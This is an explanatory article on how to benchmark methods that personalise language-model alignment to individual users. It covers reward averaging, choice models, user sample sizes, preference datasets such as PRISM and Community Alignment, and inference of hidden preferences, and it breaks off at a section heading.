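# Benchmarks for personalised alignment: what a realistic test of per-user preference methods would need to measure

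## What personalised alignment is and what a test of it must show

Personalised alignment adapts a language model's behaviour to the preferences of an individual user. It grew out of ordinary alignment, which tunes a model towards what people in general find helpful, honest and harmless. Personalised methods are meant to work within those general limits. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats universal values as the boundary within which a system may optimise for personal taste. Most of these preferences are mundane. For example, one user who asks about gene editing might want clinical figures and a statement of the uncertainties, while another might want an analogy and the practical upshot.

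A benchmark for personalised alignment is a standard test with fixed users, tasks and scoring rules that researchers can use to compare methods. Building one is harder than building an ordinary benchmark because the right answer depends on who is asking.

### Training for the average user

Developers usually align a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. Developers then use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that is higher for answers people tend to prefer. Finally, they tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The process typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, according to *Language Model Personalization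 via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). The standard reward model doesn't take the user's identity as an input, so it gives the same answer to a prompt the same score for every user.

Suppose user A likes short answers, user B likes thorough ones, and the system can offer three answers to a question. The value of each answer to each user is as follows.

| Answer | Value to A | Value to B | Average |
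|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Thorough | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Compromise | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A model tuned to average preferences gives users A and B the same compromise answer, which is neither user's first choice. Each user's regret, the difference in score between the best available answer for them and the one they receive, is 1.1 points. A system that could tell A from B would give each of them an answer that scores 3.6.

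When annotators split into unequal groups, most of the loss from pooling their preferences falls on the smaller group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on their pooled choices favours directness. A user who prefers caveats and is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a model that is wrong on all three.

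Ordinary training, which targets the average user, can fail to do the most good overall, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The reward model describes a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain the pooled choices. Pleasing this figure need not maximise average satisfaction, because choices are a poor record of how strongly people feel. The paper measures the loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers. If each person supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least roughly β/2 on some population, where β measures how sharply choices follow utilities. At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so that population gets at most about 40% of the average utility it could have had. This is a worst case, and typical populations may lose far less. The proof also suggests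 that many repeated comparisons from one person would remove the problem by revealing that person's utilities.

Deployed assistants can already collect such evidence. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) observe in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that assistants with user accounts have access to custom instructions, settings and persistent memory, and can therefore serve different users differently.

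How much real users disagree is less certain. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged only 0.04 under one standard rating method and 0.43 under another. Some of the divergence from the overall ranking is probably noise, because the study's 20 models make 190 possible pairs and some users had cast as few as 25 votes. With so few votes, even a user whose tastes matched the crowd's exactly would produce a scrambled ranking. The large gap between the two averages, which come from the same votes, is a further reason for caution.

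### The preference score and the choice rule

Most work in the field describes a user's tastes by a preference vector, written w: a list of numbers saying how much the user values each quality of an answer. A second list, r(x, y), rates answer y to prompt x on the same qualities, and these ratings are the same for every user. The user's score for the answer is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight:

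w · r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

The values in the table above come from this formula. The qualities are brevity and detail, each rated from 0 to 4. The short answer has ratings (4, 0), the thorough one (0, 4) and the compromise (2.5, 2.5). User A has w = (0.9, 0.1), so the short answer scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. User B has the reverse weights, w = (0.1, 0.9).

Papers differ in how they treat the user's weight vector, w. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) requires weights that are never negative and sum to one. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) allows negative weights, so that a user can actively dislike a quality. For example, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, each extra point of verbosity cancels three quarters of a point of helpfulness. Users in *Arithmetic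 Control* state their weights outright, whereas in *Spectral Souping* the system does not know them before the interaction begins, which is closer to ordinary use. The qualities may be a list that researchers wrote in advance, or dimensions that an algorithm extracted from many users' choices and that may have no obvious name.

The linear score is a simplification. Guan and colleagues point out that a user may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual talk, and may prefer short answers in general but long ones for expert content. Most studies still hold w constant across contexts, mainly because varying it is complicated to implement.

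A score cannot be observed directly, whereas a choice can. The Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952, connects the two by turning a score difference into a probability of choice. If d is the user's score for the first answer minus the score for the second, then

P(user picks the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have equal scores, the user picks each 50% of the time. For user A, the short answer scores 1.1 points more than the compromise, so A picks it 75% of the time. It scores 3.2 points more than the thorough answer, so A picks it 96% of the time. The rule allows for people who sometimes choose against their own taste, and who do so more often when the scores are close. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) uses a generalisation of this rule for choices among more than two answers.

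The rule also shows how pooling hides disagreement. B picks the compromise over the short answer 89% of the time and A does so 25% of the time, so in a population split equally between the two types, the compromise wins 57% of these comparisons. By symmetry, it beats the thorough answer equally often. A pooled model, trained on everybody's choices together, would score the compromise less than 0.3 higher than either alternative. That gap looks like mild general approval, although the two types of user have strong, opposed tastes.

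In a benchmark, the rule can generate the choices of simulated users, and a method can apply it in reverse to infer w from choices. But the rule is an assumption about people, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways in which human preferences depart from such a tidy model. They drift during and after labelling, they depend on context and framing, and on complex matters they can be circular, with a person preferring one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

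### The methods a benchmark has to accommodate

The simplest way to personalise a model is to put text about the user in the prompt, such as a profile, a stated preference, or passages that a search tool retrieves from the user's earlier conversations. This needs no training and works with any model, but long histories are a problem. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that prompt length is limited and that longer prompts take more computation to process. Gârbacea adds that summarising a history to make it fit loses information. A benchmark has to give these methods readable text about each user, because a table of choices alone is of little use to them.

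Other methods learn to turn a user's data into a list of numbers, called a user embedding, which they feed to the language model or the reward model. Unlike the weights in the example above, these numbers need not correspond to qualities chosen in advance. Variational preference learning (VPL) encodes a user's past choices as a point in a hidden space and uses that point to adjust the reward model. PAL also places users in a hidden space, and scores an answer by its distance from the user's point. Similar methods represent each user with a small add-on module of trained parameters, which Guan and colleagues say is under 1% of the model's size. These methods need histories from many users before they can represent a new one.

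Methods based on per-user reward weights keep the linear score and estimate its weights, w, for each person. PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, first learns a few shared base scores from many users' comparisons. It then asks a new user 10 to 20 questions, choosing each pair of answers to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. On simulated users, PReF scored 77% and VPL 78% after five answers. After 20, PReF had reached 85%, while VPL had levelled off at 80%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution, because a user's weights are more certain when their choices are consistent than when they are scattered.

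Steering at generation time changes the output without retraining the model for each user. A personal reward model can shift the probabilities of the next word as the language model writes, or pick the best of several finished answers. Chow and colleagues instead train a set of specialised models beforehand, one for each quality, and blend them in proportions suited to the user. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do something similar, with 16 to 29 specialists per task and proportions inferred from the user's choices. Steering is often paired with reward weights, which supply the target, but Shen and colleagues caution that even accurate weights do not guarantee the intended balance in the blended model. A benchmark should therefore score the answers that reach the user as well as the accuracy of the estimated weights.

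### What a test has to establish

A test of personalised alignment should show that the method inferred something about the individual user, that the user is better off for it, and that the result holds for new users. A high win rate alone need not show any of these things. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 30 comparisons each, used the first 15 to learn each volunteer's weights, and used the rest to compare personalised answers with the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is good evidence that the volunteers preferred the personalised answers, but they might have done so for reasons unrelated to personal taste, such as a clearer structure that would have pleased anyone.

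Swapping the users' models separates these explanations. If user A prefers the model fitted to A over the model fitted to B, and user B has the opposite preference, general quality cannot be the cause, because both users would prefer the better model. Shen and colleagues ran this check on six pairs of simulated users and found this pattern in all six, and again in a small trial with people. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models, also controls for general quality. It pairs answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet the particular user's needs. Current reward models do poorly on it.

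A method can learn something about A without benefiting A. A's own model may do better for A than B's model and still do worse than a good pooled model, for instance because a few noisy choices pushed the estimate of w too far. The fair comparison is with the best model that ignores the user, and the margin over it is the personalisation gain. Results are mixed. Kang cites studies in which personalised methods do better and another in which non-personalised baselines often match or exceed them, both in predicting choices and in answer quality.

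A method may do well with the users in its training data only because it has already learned from them, so a test also needs new users. Shenfeld and colleagues divide their data into four parts: training data, new prompts from the same users, new users on the same prompts, and a final test set in which both users and prompts are new. Lee and colleagues likewise report accuracy separately for users in the training data and users outside it. A benchmark without such a split provides little evidence about cold start, where a new user has little or no history.

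These requirements fix the parts of a benchmark and their order:

1. a population of users who differ enough for personalisation to matter;
2. preferences for each of them, which the method is not told;
3. the evidence from which the method may learn, such as past choices or conversations;
4. an interaction in which the method can learn more;
5. a judge of the resulting answers, whether the user, a simulated user or an AI judge;
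6. baselines and scores that express the result as a gain for the user.

The 2025 surveys found that existing benchmarks fall short on several of these points. Guan and colleagues judged them too small, in both amount of data and diversity of preferences, and found no protocols for testing whether a method carries over from one user to another or copes when preferences shift. The 12 personalised benchmarks they tabulate range from 50 items to 403,000, so not all are short of data. But 11 of the 12 do not explicitly define the dimensions of preference they test, so there is no stated target against which to check what a method has inferred. Xie and colleagues found no evaluation shared across studies. Most studies relied on mechanical text measures or on AI judges playing a described persona, and each chose its own personas, so win rates could not be compared between papers.

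## How many users a benchmark needs and how much they must disagree

A benchmark for personalised alignment needs many users for a reliable average result and many judgements from each user for reliable individual results. On a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other. The users also have to disagree, because a single model trained on everyone's judgements already works for people who all want the same thing.

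### Why users and judgements do different jobs

Suppose a team can pay for 10,000 pairwise comparisons to measure a method's accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the method predicts the answer the user picked. Some users are easier to predict than others, so suppose also that true accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The team could collect 50 comparisons from each of 200 users, or 500 from each of 20 users.

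Chance affects the average in two ways. The team may happen to recruit people who are unusually easy to predict, and the comparisons it gives them may happen to be easy ones. With U users, m comparisons from each, a standard deviation of s between users and a variance of v for a single right-or-wrong prediction, the 95% margin of error on the average is

margin = 1.96 × √(s²/U + v/(U × m))

The variance v is largest when half the predictions are right, at 2,500 squared percentage points. At that value, v/(U × m) is 0.25 in both designs because they have the same total number of comparisons. But s²/U is 0.5 with 200 users and 5 with 20 users.

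| Design | Margin on the average | Margin on one user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 users × 50 comparisons | ±1.7 points | ±14 points |
| 20 users × 500 comparisons | ±4.5 points | ±4.4 points |

Even with a million comparisons from the same 20 people, the average would have a margin of error of 4.4 points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from which 20 people the team recruited.

A researcher who treats all 10,000 comparisons as independent drops s²/U from the formula and reports a margin of about 1 point for either design. Comparisons from one user form a group, as do the many questions about each passage in some reading-comprehension tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that account for such groups. On one such test, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

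The same error shows up with real raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled existing human ratings to see how many a researcher needs to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. In a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, 500 ratings seemed enough to show a significant difference in accuracy. When the resampling kept each group of raters together with the batch of comments they had rated, the number needed rose to 2,500.

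A benchmark mostly needs the margin of error on the personalisation gain, which is the difference in accuracy between a personalised method and a pooled model. Miller advises computing such differences item by item, and the equivalent here is to test both methods on the same users and subtract user by user. If the two methods' accuracies vary equally across users and correlate at 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have if each method were tested on a separate group.

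A benchmark needs more than one comparison from each user, so that a method can learn the person's tastes from some and be tested on the rest. One comparison from each of 10,000 people would be the best design for measuring average accuracy, with a margin of about 1 point, but it would not allow this. Even 50 comparisons per user are few. A measured accuracy of 60% on 50 comparisons is compatible with guessing, and if the method uses 20 of them for learning, the remaining 30 give a margin of ±18 points. The noise also inflates the apparent differences between users. With 50 comparisons each, measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 12 points if the true standard deviation were 10, and about 7 points if the users did not differ at all.

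One solution is to split the judgements between two groups of users. For example, 200 users could give 30 judgements each and another 20 could give 200 each. The large group's judgements would be enough to estimate average accuracy to within 1.9 points, and the small group's would be enough to estimate each member's accuracy to within about 7.

### Human datasets that record who judged what

Most public preference datasets cannot support these calculations because they do not show which judgements came from the same person. According to Pandita and colleagues, the usual practice is for three to five people to label each item and for the dataset's makers to merge their labels into one before release. Anthropic's HH dataset, a standard source of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not show which annotator made which comparison.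 UltraFeedback, another common source, has no individual users because an AI model supplied its numerical ratings of four models' answers.

Identifying users helps little if each one contributes only a few judgements. PersonalSum, a set of human preferences about summaries, averages 2.7 examples per user. The public Chatbot Arena data covers 13,383 users, but only 115 of them voted 25 times or more.

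*PEARL* (2026) lists four things a dataset needs to test methods that learn from numerical rewards: lasting user identities, information about each user, numerical ratings, and several answers to each prompt. According to the paper, PRISM is the only public dataset with all four. Methods that learn from pairwise comparisons don't need numerical ratings, so a second dataset, Community Alignment, also suits them.

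For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. Participants completed a survey about themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then held up to six conversations on subjects they chose: two about anything, two about something they valued, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on earlier numbers. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two answers at each further turn. The dataset contains 68,371 rated answers from 21 models, and each answer is linked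 to the rater's pseudonymous profile.

PRISM has many users but few comparisons from each. The median participant supplies 19, enough to measure a method's accuracy for that person only to within about 22 percentage points. *Drift* (2025), which introduces a method for personalising text during generation, dealt with this by selecting six PRISM users with more than 50 comparisons each. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across users, the average over six people has a margin of error of at least 8 points.

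PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, which makes the conversations natural but means that they rarely judged the same answers. Shenfeld and colleagues could not use PRISM in its original form because their method needs several users to share a prompt. The lack of overlap also makes disagreement hard to measure. *PEARL* reports that users' mean ratings of the same model vary by a standard deviation of more than 13 points, even for the model they agree on most. But those users asked different questions and may have used the slider differently, and most of them rated any given model only once or twice. PRISM is also limited to English speakers and to models from 2023, most of which gave short answers because the researchers asked for 50 words or fewer. The participants remain useful, however. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, re-recruited 530 of them two years later to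 judge personalised models.

Community Alignment has more than three times as many comparisons per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, which reduces the margin of error for one person to about 12 points. In each turn the annotator chose the best of four answers, and for 44% of comparisons also explained the choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can observe disagreement about the same answers.

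The dataset also addresses the less obvious problem that people cannot reveal a disagreement if all the answers on offer are alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, asking each to choose between model-generated answers that the researchers had curated to express different values. The answers varied in whether they leaned towards secular reasoning or tradition, and towards self-expression or economic and physical security. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the English answers of the 21 language models tested clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained even one traditional answer.

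Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response raised that share to 60%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the choices of an AI judge, which picked whichever answer to PRISM's prompts better fitted a given value, to test whether the models could learn that value. Models trained on ordinary answers barely improved on the original, but those trained on the varied answers beat it about 70–90% of the time. Community Alignment therefore uses varied answers for the opening turn, plus one default answer. A benchmark needs such variety to detect differences in taste, but it will then probably measure more disagreement than users would show over a typical assistant's answers.

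### How disagreement limits what personalisation can gain

Suppose 90% of users prefer one answer to another, 10% prefer the reverse, and everyone picks their favourite nine times out of ten. A pooled model predicts the majority's favourite for everyone and is right 82% of the time. A perfect personalised model is right 90% of the time, because it can't predict when users will pick the answer they don't favour. Personalisation can therefore gain at most 8 points on average. If the users split evenly, the pooled model is right half the time and the possible gain is 40 points.

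The 8-point average comes entirely from minority users, who could each gain 80 points, while majority users gain nothing. A small benchmark might miss minority users. A random sample of 20 users has a 12% chance of including none, and a sample of five has a 59% chance.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured these properties in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. For disagreement between users, they counted the share of comparisons on which any user dissents, and the share on which at least 30% of users differ from the majority. They defined a user's consistency as how reliably that person makes the same choice again, and minority users as those who match the majority vote less than half the time. The room for personalisation is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the ceiling set by users' consistency.

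They applied these measures to three datasets. P-SOUPS simulates users with opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR contains human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and they used the choices of the five most active annotators. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users.

| Dataset | Users | Any dissent | At least 30% dissent | Users' agreement with the majority vote |
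|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The share of comparisons on which at least one user dissents rises with the number of users, and it counts mistakes as disagreement. If five people with identical tastes each made a mistake one time in ten, at least one of them would dissent on 41% of the comparisons that all five judged. With eight people the figure would be 57%. TL;DR's 49% therefore need not reflect much difference in taste. The simulated users never make mistakes. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements with which to measure the real annotators' consistency, but they suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9.

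Dong and colleagues then compared eight methods for predicting which of two answers a user will prefer. Two of them, an existing reward model and a pooled model, make the same predictions for every user. The simplest personalised method trains a separate reward model for each user. Conditional RM trains one shared model and puts the user's ID in the prompt, while Personalized RM learns an embedding for each user together with a shared model. Retrieval gives a language model the user's three most relevant past choices. The last two are the hidden-space method VPL and group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains on many users' data so that it can adapt to a new user from a few examples. With the largest training sets, the methods predicted the following percentages of choices correctly.

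| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Pooled model | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Conditional RM | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Retrieval | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| GPO | 81 | 59 | 51 |
| Separate model per user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Personalized RM | 88 | 68 | 86 |

Personalized RM beats the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, where users disagree about everything, by 14 on PersonalLLM, and by 4 on TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets that uses real people. A developer who saw only the P-SOUPS result would expect far more from personalisation than the TL;DR result supports.

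The ranking of methods also depends on the amount of data. On P-SOUPS, with 1,000 training samples, separate models reached 74% and Personalized RM 55%. With 10,000 samples, Personalized RM led 83% to 79%. Even the smallest of these training sets has at least 125 comparisons per user, well above the median in PRISM or Community Alignment, so the experiments give little evidence of how the methods would rank with the amounts of data that researchers have for real people.

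Another experiment on PersonalLLM tested new users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, equal to separate models trained on the full dataset. The pooled model scored 74%. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%, and briefly fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices gave 71–73%, slightly worse than the unmodified pooled model. GPO's results here are encouraging for cold start, but it was no better than guessing on P-SOUPS and fell below the pooled model on TL;DR. Its success may depend on how PersonalLLM's users differ.

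Average accuracy can mislead, as the results for one of PersonalLLM's eight users show. This user agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time, and the pooled model predicted their choices with 35% accuracy, far below the 50% expected by chance. A separate model reached 71%, while Personalized RM, the best method on average, reached 57%. GPO did best for this user, at 81%, but scored below 50% for two of the other users. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, which suggests that it learned nothing about individuals here.

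Dong and colleagues also looked for a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability from fitting individual tastes. They took a reward model that already performed well on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, reasoning and safety, and fine-tuned it on the preference data. On P-SOUPS, training a separate model for each user lowered accuracy from 92% to 82% on safety, from 84% to 77% on reasoning, and from 96% to 76% on ordinary chat. On TL;DR, these scores hardly changed.

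Personalisation does not seem to cause the loss. The pooled model, trained on the same P-SOUPS data without any information about users, fell further, to 70% on safety, 58% on reasoning and 65% on chat. It also lost more than the separate models did on PersonalLLM. Fine-tuning on these data is the more likely cause, and the contradictory choices that a pooled model has to fit may make its loss worse. A benchmark that reports a personalisation tax should therefore also report how much a pooled model trained on the same data loses.

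### How much apparent disagreement is noise

Gârbacea and colleagues compared 115 Chatbot Arena users' personal model rankings with the overall ranking, and the results seem to show very large differences between real users. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts scores after each vote, and 0.04 with a Bradley-Terry fit, which finds the scores that best explain all of a person's votes at once. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking gives most users almost no information about their own preferences.

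The Bradley-Terry figure is weak evidence for that. The study's correlations have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.28, close to what random orderings of 14 to 20 models would give (a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.28). But Elo rankings from the same votes agree with the overall ranking far more than chance would allow, so the votes do contain shared preferences, and the near-random correlations don't show that users' tastes are unrelated to the crowd's. The Bradley-Terry fit failed to recover those preferences, plausibly because the data is sparse. A standard fit has no finite best score for a model that won or lost every vote it appeared in, which happens often when a user has seen a model only two or three times.

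Gârbacea and colleagues offer the opposite explanation, that Elo hides individual differences by smoothing them towards the aggregate. But each personal Elo rating starts from the same default score and changes only with that user's own votes, so other people's votes cannot pull it towards the overall ranking.

The Elo figure of 0.43 also understates agreement, because noise in a personal ranking lowers its correlation with any other ranking. As a rough calculation, suppose all users have identical tastes, and a model one standard deviation above average in quality beats an average model 64% of the time. A user who casts 59 votes, about the average in the study, sees each of 20 models roughly six times. The user's win rate for each model then has a standard error of about 20 points, while the true win rates have a standard deviation of only 14. The expected correlation with the overall ranking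 is about 0.56 for this user, and about 0.4 for a user with 25 votes, the study's minimum.

On those assumptions, noise could account for most of the gap between 0.43 and perfect agreement. But this depends heavily on how much the models differ in quality. If the better model in the example won 76% of the time, identical tastes would produce correlations of about 0.78 for 59 votes and 0.63 for 25, and real disagreement could explain why the observed 0.43 is well below both.

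Some of the divergence may be systematic. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' model ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. Compared with predicting the average user's ratings for everyone, this cut the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry ratings, which could not happen if the divergence were pure noise. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the design of their prediction models by performance on the same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new people. Some of the divergence may also reflect different needs, since a programmer and a novelist can favour different models while sharing the same idea of a good answer.

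Asking people the same question twice measures the noise directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. Agreement was low where they had originally called one answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on the pairs with a "much better" answer. That makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the close calls that are part of ordinary use. PRISM contains some accidental repeats, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which the same person had rated identical answers to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search looked only for large gaps, so it doesn't show how common they are, but it does show that a single rating can badly misrepresent the rater's preferences.

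A benchmark could repeat perhaps one in ten comparisons for each user. Alternatively, it could split each user's votes in half, rank the models from each half and check how well the two rankings agree. If a user's two rankings agree with each other no better than they agree with the crowd's ranking, the data show no personal taste to learn.

### More users without more variety

Simulation makes it easy to create large populations of users, but the sample-size formula assumes that each additional user is drawn independently from the population of interest. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when this assumption fails in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They were training an assistant that offers help unprompted, and needed examples of when people welcome an interruption and how they like the assistant to speak. To get these examples, they had a language model play personas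 from a census-based collection, each going through a week of daily activities and reacting to the assistant's offers.

The researchers trained the assistant on 10, 100 and 1,000 personas, with 100 activities for each. Going from 10 to 100 personas clearly improved the timing of its offers and the simulated users' ratings of its help. With 1,000 personas, both were slightly worse than with 100. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the additional personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. The experiment does not rule out that the assistant's small model had instead reached the limit of what it could learn.

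The 1,000 personas were diverse by the usual demographic measures, with ages, education, occupations and regions that matched the source collection to within three percentage points. If Xuan and colleagues are right, this demographic variety did not produce similarly varied preferences.

The same repetition would make a benchmark's results look more certain than they are. If 1,000 simulated users amount to 20 distinct types, and accuracy varies between types by 10 points, the margin of error for the wider population is still about 4.4 points, as it was with 20 people. Applying the usual formula to 1,000 users would give a margin well under 1 point. Builders can check for this repetition by testing how well existing users' choices predict each new user's, and should stop counting new users as more evidence once the predictions are nearly perfect.

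## Preferences the method is not told

A benchmark has to give each of its users preferences. Many studies then give those preferences to the method as a vector and check whether its answers match them. This tests how well the method can control a language model, but an assistant in ordinary use must also find out what the user wants.

### Following a vector and finding one

Directional preference alignment, which Wang and colleagues introduce in *Arithmetic Control*, addresses only the first task. It puts the user's stated weights for helpfulness and verbosity into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. To teach the model what the numbers mean, the researchers had it write 16 answers to a prompt for each of five random pairs of weights. A reward model rated every answer for helpfulness and verbosity. The researchers kept the answer with the highest weighted score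 for each pair, trained the model on those answers, and repeated the process for four rounds.

They then tested the model on 2,000 prompts with ten pairs of weights. At any given level of verbosity, its answers scored higher for helpfulness than those of a conventionally trained model and of SteerLM, an earlier controllable model. The scores came from the same reward model that had selected the training answers. With GPT-4 Turbo as an outside judge, the new model still beat SteerLM but was only about level with the conventional one. The model did not have to work out anyone's weights in either test.

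In *Spectral Souping*, Chow and colleagues test the harder case, in which w is hidden and the system must learn how to blend its specialised models for each new user. As the user picks the better answer from each pair, the system finds the proportions that make those picks most probable under the Bradley-Terry rule. They compared the blend with a model trained by RLHF for that user alone, which is expensive but serves as a practical upper bound. On average, the blend reached 83% of that bound on general prompts, 88% on prompts for generating images and 72% on sleep coaching. These averages are imprecise because they cover only five simulated users in each domain.

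The answers in the first section's table show why a model's success at following a preference vector is little evidence that it can find one. Suppose a model always picks the best answer for the weights it receives. With user A's true weights, (0.9, 0.1), it picks the short answer, which is worth 3.6 to A. If it can't find the weights and assumes they are equal, it picks the compromise, worth 2.5, just as a model tuned to the average user would. If it mistakes A for B, it picks the thorough answer, worth 0.4. A test that supplies the weights would give this model full marks in all three cases.

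### One inference by hand

Suppose a new user belongs to one of two equally likely types. Type 1 has weights (0.7, 0.3) and type 2 has (0.3, 0.7). The user sees two answers, with qualities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), and picks the first. The choice rule is Bradley-Terry, with the score difference multiplied by a noise parameter of 4 (a higher value means less noise).

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
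| Score of the first answer | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Score of the second answer | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Difference × 4 | 0.56 | −1.36 |
| Probability of picking the first answer | 64% | 20% |

Bayes' rule says how much the choice should change the system's belief. The new probability of each type is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that this type would make the observed choice:

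P(type 1 | first answer) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.76

One choice therefore raises the probability of type 1 from 50% to about 76%. The next update starts from 76%, and a second identical choice would raise the probability to 91%.

Progress is usually slower than this, because a type 1 user picks the second answer 36% of the time, which would lower the estimated probability of type 1 to 31%. Averaged over both outcomes, one comparison with a type 1 user raises that probability only from 50% to 60%. At the average rate of evidence, reaching 95% confidence takes about seven such comparisons, although a comparison on which the types differed more would speed this up.

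If the noise parameter were 20 instead of 4, the same single choice would raise the probability of type 1 to 99.9%. A benchmark whose simulated users hardly ever choose against their own taste therefore makes their preferences much easier to infer than those of real people.

Real users also vary more than two types can represent. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses the same linear score and choice rule but lets the weights take any value, and notes that this makes the exact calculation intractable. A benchmark can avoid this by restricting the weights to a short list, so researchers can calculate the best possible guess from the evidence and compare a method's guess with it.

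*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) uses a flight-booking task to test whether a model can infer preferences it is not told. A simulated user has a weight for each of four flight features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight takes one of five values from −1 to 1. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without special training often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

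Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, measured how often three versions of a model from this work made the same recommendation as an ideal reasoner applying Bayes' rule. The untuned model did so at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on the flights that users preferred agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the ideal reasoner's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. The measure favours the last version because it was trained to imitate the ideal reasoner. The base model, Gemma 2 9B, is small and dates from 2024, so current models may well do better without such training.

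The study also found that the model trained on users' true choices held more information about the user's weights in its internal activity than its recommendations reflected. A system can therefore fail to learn the preferences or fail to act on what it has learned, and researchers can distinguish these failures using a benchmark with known weights.

An average score can also hide poor performance on some kinds of preferences. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) gave a language model only a decision maker's past choices and compared its recommendations in new problems with the true best options. The model learned some kinds of preferences reliably but persistently failed on others. A benchmark should therefore draw users from the whole range of possible weights and report results separately for different parts of that range.

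### PersonalLLM: users made from reward models

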